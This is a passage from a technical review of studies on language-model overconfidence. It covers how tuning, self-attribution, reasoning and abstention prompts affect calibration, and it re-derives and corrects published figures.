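The best evidence that the models themselves contribute to the overconfidence comes from comparing versions of the same model on the same questions. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then turns it into an assistant, and developers usually add a chat template, which marks off the user's messages from the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the effect of tuning from that of the template by testing six open models on MMLU questions in three forms: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer's letter. The table shows the larger model from each of the three families.

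| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Across all six models, tuning added an average of 0.131 to the ECE, and the chat template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose at both steps, which would have reduced overconfidence if confidence had stayed the same. The average confidence of Gemma 3 27B was at most 83% in the base version and could have been as high as 99% in the tuned version, while accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

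The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options on each question, but the figures presumably cover only the chosen answer. The smallest Gemma model has an ECE of 0.42 at an accuracy of 58%, and a model that was certain of every answer would get only about half that if all four options were counted. If so, the figures are comparable with those for the converted SimpleQA questions.

Tuning may have this effect for at least two reasons. During tuning, a separate reward model often scores the assistant's responses. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models tend to prefer confident responses whether or not they are right, so the assistant learns to sound sure. Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training on human preferences shifts probability from other plausible answers onto one. The second explanation fits the converted SimpleQA results more directly, because raw confidence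 there is the probability of a digit and doesn't depend on how sure the model sounds.

But tuning may leave much of the useful information in place. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their tuned models with a single temperature adjustment, and the same adjustment worked well for GPT-4o and Gemma on SimpleQA.

### Confidence in the model's own answer

A model may also become more confident simply because it has already given an answer. In a 2025 study, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it answer again. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictional second model. Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21, although that answer added no new information about the city. When the first answer was hidden and the advice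 was blank, Gemma's average confidence hardly changed.

Gemma also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (13.1% of cases) than when it was hidden (32.5%). In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the answer it saw.

Seeing the first answer no longer affected how often Gemma changed its mind when the researchers told it that the answer came from another model of similar size. It changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues don't give confidence figures for this test, but the boost to confidence probably disappeared too, since the two effects went together in the main experiment. They did find that a visible first answer raised confidence on their four-option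 SimpleQA questions, but they report this effect as a term in a statistical model, not in percentage points.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measures confidence directly. For each MMLU question, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, either as the assistant's answer or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was in that option. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal labels such as "very high". Three of the four inserted answers are wrong, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having had a good reason to choose the answer.

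Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's. Attributing an answer to the user reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The effect of attribution was smaller on a version of MMLU without options, at 8 to 20 points. OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.2 also showed the effect. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since one prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

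Another test is to ask a model for its confidence without asking for answers. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave models ten science questions at a time. In one condition, a model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it estimated how many it could get right, and answered the questions in a separate prompt. The table averages the ECE over nine sets of questions, covering three subjects at high school, college and expert level.

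| Model | ECE when it answers first | ECE without answering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.179 | 0.132 |

(The averages printed in the paper swap GPT-4o and Claude. The table uses the results for the individual sets, and the 58% improvement that Xu and colleagues credit to GPT-4o over ordinary stated confidence is really Claude's.)

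Asking for confidence without an answer helped mainly by lowering confidence, which improves calibration on hard questions but can worsen it on easy ones. On college biology, where Llama got about 90% right, its ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.171. Xu and colleagues also found that all three models were less sensitive to difficulty than people had been in an earlier experiment, although GPT-4o came closer to people when it didn't have to answer first.

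### Longer reasoning

More reasoning can make a model more overconfident on SimpleQA. Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the ECE by 5.5%. On free-form SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose by much more, so confidence must have increased by more than accuracy did.

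The difference makes sense because a model can work out the answer to a science problem but can't deduce who won an award. It can only find reasons why one answer seems likely. Asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra, one model reasoned that the two artists were contemporaries in the early 1960s and answered 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year is 1969.

Mei and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence. With more reasoning, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result by Lacombe and colleagues, in which larger reasoning budgets sharply lowered accuracy while confidence stayed high.

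However, training a model to reason can make it less overconfident. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on free-form SimpleQA. R1's accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 21.4% for V3, and its ECE was 0.324, compared with 0.515. The 8.3-point gain in accuracy accounts for less than half of the 0.191 drop in ECE, so R1 must also have been less confident, by roughly 11 points. The models' training also differed in other ways, and the researchers asked both to think step by step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length.

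Smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating R1 were worse calibrated on SimpleQA than chat models of the same size and architecture, with an ECE of about 0.71 compared with 0.62. But Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions each model attempted, and the larger chat model declined 2,492 questions across SimpleQA and one other test, while its reasoning counterpart declined 76. The reasoning models therefore answered many questions that the chat models had skipped, presumably because those questions were hard. This selection effect could again account for much of the difference.

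Zeng and colleagues also found that models were more confident when they reasoned briefly. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Mei and colleagues, because models reason briefly about questions that are easy for them. Mei and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning on the same questions, which is a better test of how reasoning affects confidence.

Results on other tasks are mixed too. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), longer reasoning made models more cautious on problems with several correct solutions, where a model can keep looking for ones it has missed. In the study by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Some of the reasoning models had probably memorized the life tables, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost no sign of this and had an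 ECE of 0.040. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, reasoning usually made answer probabilities less well calibrated, but it made agreement among repeated answers better calibrated in all 16 comparisons.

Having a model review its earlier reasoning can reduce its overconfidence. Mei and colleagues started a new session, showed the model its reasoning attributed to "a model", and asked for a new confidence in the answer. For the Serra question, confidence fell from 75% to 20%. Average calibration on SimpleQA improved when the prompt told the model to look for flaws but got slightly worse with a neutral prompt, so hiding who had written the answer wasn't enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident even when told to look for flaws.

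### What each cause explains on SimpleQA

These causes affect raw and stated confidence on SimpleQA differently. A model's raw confidence on the converted questions comes before its answer, so a bias toward that answer can't raise it. Reasoning can't raise it either, except in DeepSeek, which often wrote at length. Both can raise stated confidence, which the models gave after seeing their own answers. The large errors in raw confidence must therefore come mainly from the models' training and the difficulty of the questions.

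At least some of o1-preview's overconfidence came from how it stated its confidence, not from which questions it had to answer. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the confidence it stated was too high, but on the same questions it was roughly calibrated when confidence was measured by how often it gave the same answer. The way the questions were selected therefore doesn't make overconfidence inevitable, although o1-preview wasn't one of the GPT-4 models used to filter them.

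Gemma 3 27B's overconfidence can be roughly divided between the questions and the model, because there are figures for the base model on MMLU, the tuned model on MMLU, and the tuned model on the converted SimpleQA questions. All three come from questions with four options and measure confidence by the probability the model gives its answer.

| Gemma 3 27B | Accuracy | ECE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
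| Base model, MMLU | 73.0% | 0.103 | |
| Tuned model with chat template, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.245 | 0.14 |
| Tuned model, converted SimpleQA | 55.1% | 0.388 | 0.14 |

By this estimate, tuning and harder questions contribute about equally. Nearly two-thirds of Gemma's error on SimpleQA was already present on MMLU, whose questions weren't filtered against GPT-4. The increase from MMLU to SimpleQA reflects ordinary difficulty and the choice of wrong answer options as well as the filter, so the filter alone probably accounts for less than 14 points, especially as Gemma isn't an OpenAI model.

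The division could easily be wrong. The prompts differed, and the ECE doesn't show whether the base model was overconfident or underconfident. If it was underconfident, tuning had a larger effect than the table shows. Tuning may also do more harm on hard questions than on easy ones, in which case the two contributions can't be added. Running the base version of Gemma on the converted SimpleQA questions would help settle this. If its ECE stayed near 0.10, tuning would account for almost all of the tuned model's extra error. An ECE near 0.25 would mean that the questions cause poor calibration even in a model without assistant training.

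## What confidence signals track and whether models act on them

Overconfidence would do less harm if models withheld the answers they were least sure of. Kumaran and colleagues built the 2026 multiple-choice version to test whether they do. They first measured each model's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, the digit 5, for abstaining. A model that acts on its confidence should choose 5 mainly on questions where its confidence was low the first time.

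In the second prompt, the researchers also urged caution, telling the model that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and that it was better to be safe than sorry. The warning was false, because every question had a correct option, but it gave models a reason to abstain unrelated to their own knowledge. For example, a model that assumed one question in five had no correct option should have cut a confidence of 90% to 72%.

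### How often the models abstained

GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it attempted, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them.

For the other three models, some of the published figures don't add up. The table therefore uses percentages calculated from the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The last two columns compare each model's answers with those it gave when it couldn't abstain.

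| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on those | Accuracy without abstention | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 69.1% | 63.7% | 337 | 229 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.8% | 57.1% | 55.1% | 135 | 137 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 18.0% | 76.7% | 67.7% | 539 | 281 |
| Qwen 80B | 56.2% | 71.4% | 65.8% | 257 | 181 |

The correction matters most for Gemma. Its published coverage of 68.8% comes from mistakenly subtracting its wrong answers instead of its abstentions, which raises its accuracy on attempted questions to 60.5%. Its real gain over the baseline is only 2 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek's published coverage of 83.0% can't be right either, since it abstained on 82.0% of the questions. Qwen's published accuracy of 73.1% is nearly 2 points too high.

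The models lost many right answers by abstaining. GPT-4o lost about 1.5 right answers for every error it avoided, slightly fewer than the 1.75 it would have lost by skipping questions at random. If each error is penalized *p* points, as in the penalty scheme for SimpleQA, abstaining raised GPT-4o's score only if *p* was above 1.5. For DeepSeek, *p* had to be above 1.9.

GPT-4o could have chosen which answers to keep more accurately by using its own probabilities. If it had kept its original answers only to the 43.4% of questions on which its calibrated confidence was highest, about 82% of them would have been right. This estimate uses its baseline AUROC of 0.746 and assumes that confidence has a bell-shaped distribution for both right and wrong answers. The choices GPT-4o actually made achieved less than a third of that improvement in accuracy.

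### Confidence as a predictor of abstention

To measure how closely abstention followed confidence, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

$$\Pr(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's calibrated confidence from the first round, before it could abstain. *D* is the difficulty score, the share of 20 reshuffled runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the exponent is zero, which gives the indifference point:

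$$C_{50}=-\frac{\beta_0+\beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

With confidence as the only predictor, GPT-4o's $\beta_C$ is −4.87, so each ten-point increase in confidence cuts the odds of abstaining by about 39%. The fitted probability of abstaining is 78% at a confidence of 30%, 58% at 50% and 16% at 90%. GPT-4o therefore answered more often as its confidence rose, with no sharp cutoff.

GPT-4o's published indifference point is 77%, but the published coefficients for the confidence-only model give 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The true value is probably between the two, perhaps around 70%. GPT-4o's average calibrated confidence must have been within 4 points of its 63.7% accuracy, and it abstained slightly more often than it answered, so its indifference point was probably a little above that average. The published indifference points for the other models are 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek.

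Confidence was the strongest predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions, with a standardized effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the Wikipedia retrieval score or any of the ten numbers summarizing a question's meaning. Once the statistical model included confidence, neither difficulty nor the retrieval score had an effect distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o seems to have responded to its confidence given the particular options and their order, which can differ from how often it gets the question right.

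Even so, much of its behavior remained unexplained, and confidence was the best of several fairly weak predictors. The pseudo-*R*², a measure of fit that would be 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.106 with confidence alone and 0.139 with all the other predictors added.

### Cautious decisions from overconfident probabilities

GPT-4o's raw confidence was far too high, yet it abstained on more than half of the questions. Both can be true because a model can assign probabilities that are too high and still decline to answer when they fall below its threshold. If the probabilities are too high by a consistent amount, a higher threshold can compensate.

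GPT-4o was about as likely to abstain as to answer even when it had given its chosen option a raw probability of around 99% or more. This estimate comes from applying its scaling temperature of 4.1 in reverse to convert calibrated confidence back to raw confidence. If the three rival options share the remaining probability equally, a calibrated confidence of 56% corresponds to a raw confidence of 98.9%, and 77% corresponds to 99.98%. Gemma's indifference point of 38% corresponds to a raw confidence of about 89%.

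This also explains why calibrated confidence predicted abstention better than raw confidence. With the other predictors included, GPT-4o's pseudo-*R*² was 0.153 with calibrated confidence and 0.063 with raw confidence. Many raw values are bunched just below 100%, and temperature scaling spreads them out, making differences that matter to the decision to abstain easier to detect.

A cautious threshold doesn't make the probabilities accurate, however. GPT-4o also used this threshold after the researchers had urged it to be careful, so we can't infer much from it about how a model behaves under another prompt.

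### Steering Gemma's confidence

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else affects both. To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which involved changing Gemma 3 27B's internal activations while it was deciding.

They first needed a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to confidence. They selected questions that Gemma had answered correctly from a separate set with an option to abstain, and ranked them by the probability of its best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They took 25 questions from the top of the ranking and 25 from the bottom, balanced so that no answer position dominated. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then added or subtracted this vector at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

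Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it attempted was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

The intervention controlled how often Gemma answered, but did little to help the model choose which questions to answer. Going from the high-confidence extreme to the low-confidence one removed right answers to about 30% of all questions and wrong answers to about 29%. Skipping questions at random would have removed slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones.

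The vector may represent not only confidence but also a plain tendency to choose 5, because the researchers ranked the questions partly by how close Gemma was to abstaining. That tendency probably isn't all it represents, since the two groups differed more in the calibrated confidence of the best answer (0.64 and 0.29) than in that of abstaining (0.12 and 0.27).

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving confidence between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is hard to interpret because Gemma always outputs its most probable digit, so moving probability from 5, the abstention option, to the other digits is almost the same as making it answer. A vector from the first round, when 5 was not an option, would test the causal claim more cleanly.

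### Following an instructed threshold

In another experiment, the researchers told models how confident they had to be to answer a question. The model had to judge silently, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right. It had to give the answer if its confidence was above a threshold *T*, and otherwise reply 5 to seek advice from an "oracle". The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

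GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was more cautious than its instructions. Its fitted indifference threshold, at which it was as likely to answer as to abstain, was roughly

$$T_{50}=1.80\,C-97.6$$

with both confidence and threshold in percentage points. At a calibrated confidence of 80%, the result is 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%. When the threshold actually was 80%, GPT-4o had about a 75% chance of abstaining at that confidence. The line also reaches zero at a confidence of 54%, so on less certain questions GPT-4o would tend to abstain even if any confidence above zero was enough to answer.

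These percentages depend on the researchers' correction. GPT-4o could not write down a rating, and the one it would have given may differ from its calibrated confidence. But GPT-4o abstained too often, whereas an unstated rating as inflated as its raw probabilities should have led it to abstain too rarely.

Results for the other models depend on the difficulty score used. The published indifference thresholds match the coefficients only if that score is zero, the score for a question that GPT-4o never answered correctly. The last column uses the average difficulty instead. For GPT-4o, the value in that column comes from a version of the fit with more predictors, which are also set to their averages.

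| Model | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence | Published indifference threshold at 80% confidence | At average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 70% |

After the correction, DeepSeek seems to have answered questions of average difficulty too readily at this level of confidence, although Kumaran and colleagues describe it as close to ideal. The other three models were too cautious.

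How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold, but choosing the most effective prompt makes the response look stronger than it would be with ordinary wording.

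Higher thresholds also improved accuracy less than a user might expect. For GPT-4o, each ten-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on attempted questions by about 1.1 points, so raising it from 10% to 90% would add only about 9 points.

### Stating the cost of an error

Users may know how much an error would cost them without knowing what confidence threshold that implies. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of *λ* points for a wrong answer. If a model's confidence is *c*, its expected score for answering is $c-\lambda(1-c)$, so it should answer only if

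$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 requires a confidence of at least 50%, a penalty of 10 requires 91%, and a penalty of 100 requires 99%.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on graduate-level science questions, school mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Raising the penalty for wrong answers as high as 100 barely changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

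The researchers then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence to decide whether the model should answer or abstain. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.517 to −0.169, after adjusting for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, which suggests that their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not acted on. But every score remained below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Stated confidence was still too high to be a safe basis for deciding when to answer. For example, Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89% on this test and an expected calibration error of 0.50.

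These results may differ from those on SimpleQA because the tasks differ. Kumaran and colleagues either pressed the model to be cautious or gave it the threshold directly, whereas a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. Gemma's failure with the first threshold prompt fits this explanation, since it shows that a model can have a usable confidence signal and not apply it. A direct test would be to give the same models the same SimpleQA questions, with a penalty in one condition and the equivalent threshold in the other.

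### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

On the converted questions, stated confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the two predicted abstention about equally well. The table gives the pseudo-*R*² for each model when the researchers added one or both kinds of confidence to difficulty, retrieval scores and question meaning.

| Model | With calibrated confidence | With stated confidence | With both |
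|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Using both gave a better fit than either alone for every model, so each contains some information about abstention that the other lacks. This remained true after Kumaran and colleagues corrected stated confidence with isotonic calibration. It was also true when they told models which threshold to use, although stated confidence then added almost nothing for DeepSeek.

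Gemma had no option to abstain in the first round, but its activations just before it answered predicted whether it would abstain later. The AUROC was 0.77, even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence. They don't know what extra information the activations contained, but it doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers are right. The activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and what they added about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

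### Confidence as readiness to commit

In the June 2026 follow-up, Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. A separate prompt then included the model's answer, and the model either committed to showing it to a fictional user or abstained. Models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every test, but for the models that answered without reasoning, the difference was 3 to 22 percentage points.

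For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting the decision to abstain and another for predicting whether the answer was right. The difference between them is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that the measure predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. Across eight model configurations and four tests, including the converted SimpleQA questions, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and indistinguishable from zero for calibrated confidence. Models that reason before answering also show the gap for stated confidence, which was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and test.

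The false warning about missing answers doesn't explain the gap. The standard prompt in this study repeated the warning, but Kumaran also used a neutral prompt without it. With the neutral prompt, the models that answered without reasoning abstained less often, but stated confidence still had a larger gap than calibrated confidence in every combination where the ratings came from the ten verbal classes.

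A gap between the two AUROCs doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of its chance of being right, and the model abstains whenever that estimate is below 60%. The estimate then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it may predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.6. The gap is 0.4 even though the stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness.

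Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that calibrated confidence can predict. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The part of calibrated confidence that stated confidence couldn't predict had median AUROCs of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate readiness to commit to an answer.

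But the test may not rule out a poor estimate of correctness. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. That is true only if the noise doesn't affect whether the model abstains. A model might have equally good evidence for two answers but, because of noise, rate one at 70% and the other at 50%. If it abstains below 60%, the noise determines which answer it withholds, even though the noise is unrelated to which answer is right. This would produce the same pattern as a separate readiness to commit.

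Either way, a model's high stated confidence is stronger evidence that it will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

In experiments on Gemma 4 31B, the model's decision whether to abstain was largely predictable before it was offered the choice. Kumaran recorded the model's activations just after it had seen its answer to a converted SimpleQA question and before the prompt that let it abstain. A linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations.

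Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with vectors from this first stage, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment. One vector represented stated confidence after removing its overlap with calibrated confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. A corresponding vector for calibrated confidence also changed the abstention rate, so both signals seem to influence whether the model abstains.

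### Training a model to predict its accuracy

If stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness, one remedy is to train models to predict when they will be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to do this on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model saw the question and its options and, before answering, had to predict its accuracy, defined as the probability it gave to the correct option.

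Before training, the models' stated predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that Yax and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Part of the improvement may come from a change in method, because they read the later predictions from the models' activations instead of asking the models for a number.

The models had partly learned to predict something else, which the researchers call output consistency. It measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option, whether or not that option is correct. For a question with *M* options that have probabilities $p_i$,

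$$\text{consistency}=1+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of about 0.88. Its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if another option is correct, but its consistency is the same in both cases.

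On medical topics outside the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero because it firmly preferred a wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

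Most of the other models showed the same pattern. Those trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on other arithmetic questions, but their predictions followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how consistent its answers are on any subject, but has to learn from experience how often it is right on a particular one. A model may therefore be as confident in a wrong answer it gives consistently as in a correct one.

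This limits what such training can achieve on unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can already calculate consistency from the option probabilities, so a model that has learned to report it adds little. Consistency also can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. The researchers didn't test SimpleQA, but it probably produces many such errors because of how its writers chose the questions. Training on similar factual questions might help a model recognize subjects on which it is unreliable, but Yax and colleagues found little sign that this ability carries over to new subjects.
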